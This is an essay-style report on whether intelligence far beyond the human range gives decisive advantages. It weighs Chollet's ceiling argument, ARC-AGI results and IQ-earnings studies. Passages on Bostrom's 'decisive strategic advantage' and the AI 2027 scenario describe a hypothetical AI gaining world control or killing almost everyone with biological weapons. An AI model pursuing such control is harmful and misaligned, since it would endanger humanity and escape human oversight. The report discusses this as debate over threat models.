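# Intelligence denialism: whether intelligence beyond the human range gives decisive advantages

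## The dispute and its terms

"Intelligence denialism" is a label critics use for a set of views about machines far more intelligent than any human. People who hold these views regard intelligence as one input among many. They expect extra intelligence to bring smaller and smaller advantages beyond roughly the level of a clever person, and they expect familiar economic patterns to continue after such machines exist. Their opponents expect the machines to outdo humanity in science, persuasion and business, and to win a contest for power if one broke out.

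"Intelligence denialism" is a hostile label, so this report uses neutral names. The limited-returns view is that intelligence beyond the human range does not give decisive advantages. Critics who use the label hold the high-returns view, that it does.

### What "more intelligent" means

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task rather than just one. A pocket calculator lacks it, even though it does long division better than any person. According to the reference entry *General intelligence*, human intelligence applies to far more problems than a chimpanzee's, though not to every problem, and a machine could be general in this sense but still weaker than a person. The human range is the span of ability from ordinary people to the most able who have ever lived.

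The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose mailing-list post *FAQ* (1998) defines it as any intellect that "greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that was brilliant at physics but bad with people would not qualify. Bostrom left open what a superintelligence runs on (a neural network, a web of computers, a human brain with extra circuitry) and whether it has conscious experiences. The post also mentions a distinction between weak superintelligence, which is roughly a human mind running much faster, and strong superintelligence, which is also better in quality. Much of the dispute depends on that distinction, because someone can accept that machines could think much faster than humans while denying that the quality of their thinking would be better.

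Some critics dispute the premise that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified this assumption, and notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. A philosophy paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), also rejects a single scale of intelligence. This creates a difficulty for both sides, because a very capable system may fail at tasks that look easy, so its failures do not prove it unintelligent, and a high score on an IQ test does not prove it able at anything else.

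If that is right, a phrase like "a thousand times smarter than Einstein" is probably meaningless. The dispute remains, though, because Bostrom's definition compares performance field by field and needs no common unit. One can still ask how much better than the best human a machine could be at forecasting, drug design or salesmanship, and how much the difference would matter.

### Returns to intelligence

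That last question is about returns to intelligence, meaning how much results improve when ability rises and everything else stays fixed. In noughts and crosses, extra ability soon stops helping. A bright eight-year-old can learn to draw every game against a perfect opponent, so even a supercomputer could do no better than draw against that child. In proving theorems, ability keeps helping, because there is always a harder theorem and a better mathematician can prove some that a worse one cannot. AI has been improving quickly at mathematics. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, the company had been pleased with its models' grade-school maths.

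If *f*(*a*) is the result that a mind of ability *a* gets at some task, with its tools, data, money and time all fixed, then the returns to intelligence are the slope of *f*. The headroom is the gap between the best possible result and the best human's result. It is zero in noughts and crosses and plainly more than zero in mathematics, though nobody knows how large it is there.

The curve can go flat for two reasons. The task may leave no room for improvement, as in noughts and crosses, or some other input may be in short supply, which is called a bottleneck. A brilliant chef with one small oven, for example, will not serve many more dinners than a competent chef with the same oven. The economist Tyler Cowen was referring to bottlenecks when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that with much more intelligence "the other constraints in your system become a lot more binding". The distinction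 matters because people can sometimes remove a bottleneck, as when the chef buys a second oven, and greater intelligence might help them do it, whereas no amount of intelligence will win a game of noughts and crosses against sound play.

### The two claims

In *On Dwarkesh's 3rd podcast with Tyler Cowen*, Mowshowitz (2024) criticises Cowen for holding both of the disputed claims. The first is that intelligence beyond the human level would not matter very much. The second is that the world would keep following the rules and heuristics of economics even with such intelligence in it. Economists worked those rules out by studying societies in which humans did nearly all the thinking. The second claim extends them to a society of superintelligent machines, which would be out of distribution, meaning outside the range of conditions from which the rules were learned.

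One can accept either of these claims without the other. In a January 2024 interview, partly reprinted in Joy Buchanan's *Is the universe legible to intelligence* (2024), Patel asked Cowen to imagine billions of AI copies exchanging knowledge with one another. An economy with billions of new workers might change radically even if no single copy were much smarter than a person. Conversely, machines might reason far better than people while power stations and clinical trials still took years, in which case standard economics would need little revision.

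### The label, and what it does not cover

The label seems to have come from an argument about that same interview. Cowen said he was not sure that, somewhere past "GPT, say 5.5", one could just "turn up the dial on smarts" and get, for example, a theory uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics. He added that the universe may not be that legible. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called this "superintelligence denialism" in February 2024. He took Cowen to mean that no mind can much exceed a generally smart human, except perhaps in clock speed.

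The economist Buchanan saw no denialism in Cowen's view. She took him to be saying that the universe may be illegible to the kind of intelligence that learns from human writing. A ceiling on minds and a limit on what any mind can find out about the world are separate reasons to expect low returns from greater intelligence, and evidence against a ceiling would not be evidence against the limit.

By August 2026 the phrase had been shortened to "Intelligence Denialism", which Mowshowitz (2026) uses in *The Three AI Pills* for the belief that extra intelligence never counts for much, however much of it a mind has. He adds that people who believe this often play down what the cleverest humans achieve too. The term is pejorative. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) complains that a related term, "AI denialism", smears thoughtful critics as mentally disordered. The complaint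 has some force here too, because "denial" suggests that the facts are settled, and we don't yet have the facts about machines that greatly exceed the best humans at nearly everything.

AI denialism is a different position from intelligence denialism. Mounk (2026), in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, distinguishes three grades of it in press coverage, beginning with articles that dismiss AI as incompetent. That first claim has become very hard to maintain. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites the proof while describing what he calls responsible AI scepticism, whose holders accept that AI is improving fast and doubt only that superintelligence will soon arrive and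 remake the world. Mowshowitz quotes a similar remark from Dean Ball, a policy writer who thinks an AI takeover highly unlikely. Ball calls the debate over whether AIs would make mathematical breakthroughs settled, and finds it frustrating that people are still having it.

This dispute is separate from the debate over IQ tests, which rank people against one another. That debate concerns differences within the human range. *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged* reports that estimates of how much genes explain these differences range from a few per cent of the variance to more than half. Whether someone trusts the tests does not determine whether they fear superintelligence.

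Doubting that anyone will build a superintelligence is also different from believing in limited returns, although people constantly confuse the two. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create one, that nobody knows how to or even whether it is possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. That is a forecast about engineering, whereas the limited-returns view is about how much a superintelligence would change if somebody did build one. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* uses separate nicknames for the two camps, "Fizzlers" for people who expect AI to stall and "How-skeptics" for people who ask how a superintelligence could do the damage.

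Some work addresses both questions at once. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines whether superintelligence is near and whether it could bring the benefits its promoters promise. It concludes that there is not enough reason to think a system able to solve humanity's major problems is close, and so not enough reason to run substantial risks to get it. Because this conclusion combines the two questions, a reader interested only in returns has to separate them.

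### From ability to control

The high-returns view holds that greater ability gives better predictions, stronger persuasion and faster discoveries, that these bring wealth, and that wealth together with the abilities that produced it brings control. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay called *Superintelligence*, starts from human history. He argues that people dominate the Earth because of their brains, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. His later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), extends the argument to control with a comparison to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Critics have disputed the individual steps for about as long. One of them, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, gave a talk, *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), that sets out the premises of Bostrom's argument one at a time.

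Some links in the argument matter more than others. Prediction, persuasion and discovery are separate sources of advantage, and a machine that forecasts elections no better than a good pollster might still invent things that nobody else can. A sceptic who shows that one of the three can't improve much beyond the human level therefore weakens the case but doesn't defeat it. Wealth may not even be necessary for control. Mowshowitz accuses Cowen of inconsistency for suggesting that AI could make somebody a hegemon while doubting that it could sustain economic growth of 10 per cent a year. The two beliefs are compatible if someone can gain control without that growth, as many people have done by seizing power in poor countries. But a sceptic who showed that nothing leads to control would defeat the claim about takeover, whatever happened to science and incomes.

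The term for the last step in the chain, "decisive strategic advantage", is also Bostrom's. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination", which means a lead large enough to prevail even if everyone else resists. How large that lead must be depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a machine that could overpower a world of unaided humans might fail in a world full of other machines almost as good. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

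### How much each side asserts

People on the same side of this dispute can disagree widely. The most sceptical position is that ability above the human range brings no real gain. On this view, no mind can think better than a smart human, and a machine can at best imitate one faster, more cheaply and with a better memory. François Chollet, an AI researcher who regards intelligence as a ratio with an upper bound, comes nearest to this position among well-known figures, though he does not think that individual humans have quite reached the bound. Mowshowitz replies that a machine with every human skill, running at high speed and in many copies, would outclass everyone even if it never had a thought beyond human reach.

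Most of the prominent sceptics expect a large but bounded gain. Cowen thinks AI will be highly productive within a still recognisable economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks the AI companies misunderstand what intelligence is. The psychologist Steven Pinker recalls in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that he has doubted AI doomsday scenarios in print since 2018. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but concedes that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

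A stronger claim is that superintelligence would be enough to beat humanity. Bostrom argues that it could be enough, and Mowshowitz argues that it would be in sufficiently open competition. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

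The most extreme position is that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, though it is hard to find anyone who defends it in those words. The journalist Timothy B. Lee nevertheless sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near omnipotence and people, himself included, who do not. A commentator who goes by Adi suspects a trick in which "superintelligence" means an all-powerful being in one sentence and the likely product of current research in the next. Mowshowitz, who quotes them both, grants that this happens but says he more often meets the opposite argument, that because a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, it would be a more or less normal technology.

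Both inferences skip the middle of the scale, where nearly all the serious disagreement lies. An ability can have an upper limit far above the human level, and a machine can surpass the best human without being able to do whatever its owner likes. An example from the same essay shows how easily people misplace the limits. The technologist Ramez Naam quoted with approval a line from the blog *The Singularity is Nearer* saying that no AI output, however good, can turn lead into gold. Physicists had done this in 2025, but at a cost that made it pointless. The obstacle is expense, and the two sides would give very different estimates of how far a superintelligence could reduce an expense like that.

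## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

The best-known argument for a ceiling comes from Chollet, who designs tests of AI ability. In two posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith reprints in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet argues that intelligence is a conversion ratio, not a quantity like height that can keep rising. The ratio is how much ability to handle new situations a mind gets from a given amount of experience, and it has a best possible value. He therefore compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since further polishing hardly changes a ball that is already nearly round.

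Chollet concedes that clever individuals are not quite at the ceiling on intelligence. He also grants that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these by using tools.

The argument for a ceiling near the human level requires both that a limit exists and that humans are already close to it. The first claim doesn't support the second. For example, the usual mathematical measure of roundness has a maximum of 1, the score of a perfect ball, and a cube scores about 0.81. Someone who knows only the maximum can't tell how close a particular object comes to it.

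In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, uses the label "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of taking comfort from a limit without asking how high it is. A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but a fireproof suit would not save someone standing next to it.

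### Whether the bound follows from Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already given the idea a formal version. His complaint was that AI researchers kept measuring skill at particular tasks, and a developer can buy skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Without most of its notation, the formula is:

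*I* = average over tasks of (*w* × *S* × *G*) ÷ (*P* + *E*)

*S* is the skill the system reaches at a task, and *w* is the value we place on that skill. *G*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the difficulty of generalising, meaning how much the test situations require that practice did not teach. *P* is the system's prior knowledge, and *E* is the relevant new information it took in while practising. Suppose two systems both start with *P* = 0.2 and reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar game. If one needs *E* = 0.8 and the other *E* = 1.8, the denominators, *P* + *E*, are 1 and 2, so the first system is twice as intelligent at that game.

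For a fixed set of tasks, a bound more or less follows. Skill can't exceed the best possible play, and *G* can't exceed 1. *P* + *E* can't approach zero either because, lucky guesses aside, a learner has to get information about the solution from its priors or its experience. Even a perfect learner can't get more information from ten examples than they contain. But the bound depends on which tasks are averaged, and the formula can't be used to work out how close humans are to it. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that there was "no *a priori* reason" to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound. He thought engineers might build systems that generalise better than people, or over a wider range of tasks.

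He also listed things that people do badly, such as planning more than a few years ahead, multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads and navigating in four dimensions. People are very good at finding the shortest route that visits every point in a small set on a page. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. The two tasks look almost the same, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

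A mind's abilities also depend on how much experience it has, not just on how efficiently it learns. Even if every mind learned at the best possible rate, one with a thousand times more experience could know far more. MIRI gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself for three days. It might score low under Chollet's definition because it needed an enormous number of practice games, but it became far stronger than any human.

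Even where there is little room for improvement, using it up can matter a great deal. On a chart of accuracy per step, a rise from 98 to 99.9 per cent would look small, like the last bit of polishing on Chollet's ball. But suppose a job has a hundred steps and nobody catches mistakes along the way. A worker who gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes without an error in about 13 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent, to 90 per cent.

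### Evidence from Chollet's own tests

Chollet built a set of puzzles, called ARC, to measure intelligence in his sense. The original puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. For years people did far better than machines, which suggested that humans had an unusually good conversion ratio. Towell is otherwise a critic of Chollet, but *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* accepts this evidence, citing human scores of about 85 per cent and much lower ones for AI.

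That comparison is out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on the second version of the puzzles scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts the player into small games without explaining the rules or the goal and counts the actions the player needs, a measure that ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* links to Chollet's definition. A score of 100 per cent means using no more actions on any level than the human baseline, which is set by people playing the game for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score for a leading model as 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July. By September it was 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra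 on ARC-AGI-3*. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a different test set-up.

So in about six months machines went from very poor to roughly human performance on a test that rewards quick learning, which people were supposed to be best at. This doesn't show that machines are far better than people, because scores stop at 100. A player who needed a tenth as many moves as a human would get the same score as one who needed just as many. Chollet could also object that the test counts only the moves made during the game. A language model has already read a large part of the internet, and his formula would include all the relevant reading in the denominator. Still, anyone arguing that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence now needs evidence other than a gap on these tests.

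### One scale or many

Towell accepts that people are close to the optimum in learning from few examples but denies that this makes them close to it in general. On this view, intelligence has many dimensions, and the human mind is near the optimum in some and far from it in others. It falls furthest short in the number of things it can consider together, which is about seven.

Towell bases part of this on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is weak support because that average includes worlds without any pattern, in which a thousand heads in a row give no information about the next toss. Chollet used the same theorem in his earlier essay to argue that general intelligence does not exist, and MIRI replied that we don't live in a patternless world. By 2019 Chollet also acknowledged that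 the theorem's assumption does not fit our universe. His list of things people do badly is better evidence for Towell's view than the theorem is.

MIRI's reply also shows how one learner can be more general than another without assigning IQs. The task is to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. The crudest rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal if that is the true figure and bad otherwise. Laplace's rule is better because it learns from the tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads in a row the probability of another is 5/6. But if the coin repeatedly goes heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss and misses the pattern, which a person notices within a few rounds. Solomonoff induction is an ideal procedure that does better than a person.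 It considers every possible computer program and favours the short ones, so it learns any pattern that a short program can produce. No real computer could run it. It shows that better prediction than ours is possible in principle, but not how much better a physical machine could do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, also accept that intelligence is not one number. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, they agree that greater intelligence may not always bring a matching gain in power and that abilities can plateau, but they see no reason for the plateaus to lie near the human range. Animals' abilities don't fit on a single scale either, yet humans are far more capable than chimpanzees. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the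 point with a spoof paper claiming to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a forty-foot snake six inches wide is bigger than a person depends on what you measure, but a jumbo jet is bigger on any sensible measure.

The logic behind the joke can be shown by scoring each mind on a list of abilities. A mind that scores at least as high as another on every ability, and higher on some, is more able however you weight the abilities. If each mind scores higher on some abilities, which one is more able depends on the weights, and there may be no correct weights.

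In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect machines to be superhuman at many things and subhuman at others, and think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at practically everything. They argue that AI systems work so differently from brains that they will have different strengths and make different mistakes. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Experiments suggest that such programs are responding consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see.

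If they are right, there is no single ceiling either, and the question has to be asked separately for each ability. Smith conjectures that humans may be near the maximum at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from very little data. Smith also remarks that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart normal person if you asked him where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better than that at choosing lunch. A machine with uneven abilities would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and its weaknesses might give people a way to resist it, depending on what they were. A machine that far surpassed every virologist would still be alarming, even if it was weak in unrelated areas.

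### The evolutionary argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already about as good as possible at many real tasks, because the remaining errors are irreducible. The AI Futures Project replies that people have always tended to mistake the best performance they have seen for the best possible. The ablest person in a village of a hundred will lose to the ablest in a city of a million. It compares setting the limit at the current human record to clocking the fastest sprinter at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

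The argument from records is weaker than it seems, because athletes also break records in sports where they are close to a limit, by smaller and smaller margins. The group's point about evolution is stronger. Natural selection shaped human brains for life on the African savanna, where nobody gained much from being the best possible forecaster or physicist. It also had to work by small steps from whatever was already there. MIRI notes that no animal has steel bones, though engineers easily put steel into buildings. The birth canal also limits the size of the human brain, whereas an AI can run in a data centre as large as its owner can afford.

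Another version of the argument, which Bostrom included in his 2014 book, holds that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation. The first creature past a threshold is usually only just past it, as the first vertebrates on land were presumably bad at walking. Our ancestors' brains grew slowly over millions of years. Once some of them could farm, write and do science, they went from villages to spacecraft within about ten thousand years, which gave natural selection little time to make them much cleverer.

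However, people with roughly modern bodies and brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so they may have lacked a stable climate or accumulated know-how rather than intelligence. In that case, humans could be well above the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation. The argument also doesn't establish an upper limit. Humans could be near both limits only if that minimum were nearly the greatest intelligence any mind could have, which would be a strange coincidence.

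Some people think intelligence has a ceiling near the human level because the human mind is universal. Given enough time and paper, they argue, a person can follow any procedure that a computer can, so no higher kind of mind is possible. But even if two minds can follow the same procedures, the difference between them is very large if only one can finish. A language model with a hundred billion active parameters does roughly a hundred billion multiplications to produce a single word. A person doing one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 30,000 years.

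### Advantages that survive a ceiling

A ceiling of Chollet's kind limits only the quality of thought, not its speed or what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, which comes from many minds working together. Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out time, energy and computing power, though he mentions them as other kinds of efficiency that researchers might want to measure. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ a millionfold in how fast they think.

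Copying may matter even more. As Smith points out, the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas a society can get more artificial ones by building data centres. Training one surgeon takes more than twenty years, but once a developer has trained a model, another copy needs only the hardware to run it. A copy can also combine knowledge that no one person has time to acquire, such as organic chemistry, patent law and advertising.

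Chollet's claim that tools can make up the difference is hardest to defend in the case of memory. Towell objects that a notebook stores things without widening working memory. Someone with 500 measurements in a notebook can look up any of them but still has to compare a few at a time, and 500 items make 124,750 pairs. Some patterns don't show up in any small group. Suppose eight switches are set at random, except that an even number are always on. Any seven of them look like coin tosses, although together they determine the position of the eighth. Anyone who suspects the rule can check it with a pencil, which favours Chollet, but someone who doesn't suspect it could study groups of seven for ever without finding it, which favours Towell.

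Towell's real-life example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of all their parts, a problem biologists had been unable to solve for decades. Chollet could fairly reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built and use. But "tools" would then include machines whose reasoning no human can follow, so the claim that people have access to the same advantages is not very reassuring to anyone worried about such machines.

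Experiments with ARC-AGI-3 suggest that both of them have a point. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning instead of losing it as the game went on. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues had models write out each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened, and the models scored about 99 per cent on the public games. Memory clearly helps a lot, apart from whatever the underlying model contributes, but in these cases fairly ordinary tools supplied it.

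### A thousand fast copies

Suppose a machine could reason exactly as well as a good human researcher, but fifty times as fast. It could work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas a researcher works perhaps 2,000. Each copy would therefore do 50 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 219 researcher-years of thinking in one calendar year, and a thousand copies would do 219,000. One copy would take about 33 days to solve a mathematical problem that would take a person twenty years of full-time thought.

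That would be an extraordinary asset, but it would not produce 219,000 times the results. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. One copy could do the eight years of thinking in about two weeks, but the two years of waiting would remain, so the project would go about five times as fast. In general, if a fraction *q* of the time is spent waiting and thinking speeds up *k* times, the whole project speeds up by 1 ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ *k*). With *k* = 219, the project goes just under twice as fast if half the time is spent waiting, and about 41 times as fast if a fiftieth is.

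MIRI guesses that running AI researchers' minds a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress fifty times. By this formula, that would mean researchers now spend only about 2 per cent of their time waiting. MIRI also guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up the work by at most five times, and a fivefold gain would mean that computing takes about 80 per cent of the time. Those shares can't both be right if the work stays the same. MIRI says the work would change, because researchers who thought that fast would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. People do adapt to bottlenecks in this way, so the formula underestimates the speedup when they can switch to a quicker experiment, though they may not be able to when a law requires a two-year trial.

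Adding copies also helps less than adding speed if the copies can't divide up the work. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online. MIRI cites this result as evidence that human brains combine badly. Machines might combine better, since they could exchange far more information than people can by talking.

The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand copies each estimate a quantity and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates leaves a typical error 71 per cent as large as a single copy's. Averaging the estimates of four people who are each as accurate as a copy, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1, reduces it to 57 per cent. A developer could make the copies more varied by training them differently, but would then have to pay for training more than once.

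## What differences among humans, and between humans and apes, show

Psychologists have measured returns to intelligence within the human range for about a century. Extra IQ apparently keeps bringing extra achievement above a score of about 120, which roughly one person in eleven reaches. The threshold hypothesis, an older idea similar to the limited-returns view, says the gains stop there. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, calls it "well known and well loved" but apparently false. If it were true, it would be a strong hint that machines would gain little from exceeding human intelligence, because gains that had run out among bright undergraduates would be unlikely to start again further up.

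### Within the top 1 per cent

The main evidence against a threshold comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. Stanley gave the SAT, an American university entrance exam written for 17-year-olds, to 12- and 13-year-olds who had mostly come in the top 3 per cent on school tests. School tests can't rank such children, because they all get nearly everything right, but their SAT scores varied widely. Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, notes that IQs in the top 1 per cent run from about 137 to beyond 200, which is more than a third of the whole range.

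*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on over 2,300 of these children, all in the top 1 per cent. It divides them into quarters by score at 13 and compares their outcomes more than 25 years later. The top quarter did better than the bottom quarter on every outcome. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?* gives the ratios as 3.56 for earning a doctorate, 3.01 for holding a patent, 2.31 for an income in the national top 5 per cent, and between 4.55 and 4.97 for literary or scholarly publications.

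RIOT IQ, a testing company, mistakenly presents these odds ratios as "times more likely". For common outcomes, an odds ratio substantially overstates how much more likely one group is to achieve something. Lubinski and Benbow's earlier review, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, reports that 30 per cent of the children who scored at least 500 on either half of the SAT later earned doctorates, compared with 50 per cent of those who scored at least 700. The odds of earning a doctorate were 3 to 7 in the first group and 1 to 1 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.33, but the second group was only 1.67 times as likely to earn one. The two ratios are closer for rare outcomes, such as patents.

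Greater ability keeps improving the odds of high achievement, but it guarantees very little. Of 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000, Lubinski and Benbow report that 44 per cent had doctorates, 15 per cent had patents and only 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2015) reports that 4.1 per cent of the less selective cohorts had tenure at a major research university.

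The study's staff offered the children services such as fast summer courses. In a comment under Stewart-Williams's post, a reader relays an objection from the writer Erik Hoel that 95 per cent of one sample had some form of academic acceleration. If nearly everyone had it, acceleration alone can't explain why the top scorers did better than the rest, but the top scorers may well have got more out of it. Children who scored 700 could absorb at least twice as much in a three-week course as children who scored 500. The study therefore measures ability in people whom schools were trying to help. That may be a reasonable model for a machine, since a company that had spent billions on one would presumably give it every opportunity.

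The scores themselves could also create opportunities, because American universities use the SAT to choose students. But the differences remained similar after controlling for people's level of education and the quality of their university, so admissions decisions probably don't explain the whole effect.

### A plateau in Sweden, and none next door

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Swedish conscripts. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test scores of 59,000 men to their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, roughly an IQ of 115, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

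The curve may flatten only because the army's scale is coarse. The scale has nine bands, each half a standard deviation wide except for the two at the ends, which are open. The top band therefore includes everyone above about IQ 126. A man at 127 and a man at 160 get the same score, so if the highest earners included more men near 160, the data would not show it.

The economist Marko Terviö could check this because Finland also tested its conscripts and kept the detailed results. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), he plotted the same graph for several hundred thousand Finnish men, once with the nine bands and once with nearly continuous scores. The finer scale hardly changed the shape, and neither version had a plateau. The Finnish and Swedish curves looked almost the same below the top tenth of earners, but above it the Finnish curve got steeper. Men in the highest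 band made up 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners in Finland, whereas in Sweden their share fell sharply at the very top.

The relationship between intelligence test scores and earnings is similar in Norway and Finland. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), used data on over 350,000 men in each country and found that the relationship was steepest in the upper tail. Men in the top 1 per cent of earnings scored about one standard deviation higher than men in the middle.

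So the band widths probably didn't create the Swedish plateau, and neither did chance, because the top 1 per cent of the Swedish sample is about 590 men, enough to estimate their average score to within a tenth of a standard deviation. Terviö suggests that the countries may differ in how rich people divide their income between wages and capital gains, or in how hard future high earners tried on the test, but calls the difference a mystery. Until someone explains it, the Swedish result is weak support for a general limit on how much ability can raise earnings.

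The flat Swedish graph would be fairly weak support even if every country showed the same pattern. Keuschnigg and colleagues measure how able high earners are, whereas returns to intelligence are about how much able people earn. Average ability can be the same in two pay bands even when ability greatly improves a man's chance of reaching either. Suppose that, of 100 very able men, 20 per cent reach the top pay band and 30 per cent reach the one below it, while for 2,000 fairly able men the figures are 2 and 3 per cent. The top band then has 20 very able men and 40 fairly able ones, and the band below has 30 and 60. Average ability is identical in the two bands, so the graph would be flat, but a very able man is still ten times as likely as a fairly able one to get into either band.

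Luck can even make average ability fall at the highest levels of success. In a model by Denrell and Liu, described in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, early success makes later success more likely. Moderately skilled people are much more common than extremely skilled ones, so when luck matters a lot, most of the people at the very top are moderately skilled and lucky. When Terviö reversed the Finnish graph to plot earnings against ability, earnings rose across the whole range of scores, slightly faster at the top. Finnish patents show a similar pattern. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of men below the median.

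Selection can also hide returns. Height helps enormously in basketball, but among professional players it is a much weaker predictor of who scores the most points, because short men only get into the league if they are unusually good at something else. Park criticises science professors on similar grounds for saying that maths scores "don't mean much". Nearly all their applicants score in the top 700s out of 800, so the professors don't see how students with lower scores would do.

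### Chief executives

If the argument is about power rather than pay, people who run large organisations are a more relevant group than high earners in general. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used Swedish conscription data on 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, which is bright but still leaves hundreds of thousands of brighter people in a country of Sweden's size. His pay was in the top 0.1 per cent.

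The army also had psychologists interview each conscript and rate qualities like persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. On this rating the median large-company boss was in the top 8 per cent. In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview got a weight of 58 per cent, the cognitive test 31 per cent and height 12 per cent, so a centimetre of height counted about as much as one IQ point. Large-company bosses earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for all three traits. Men who had a better combination of traits and worked in management without running a large company outnumbered these bosses by more than a hundred to one.

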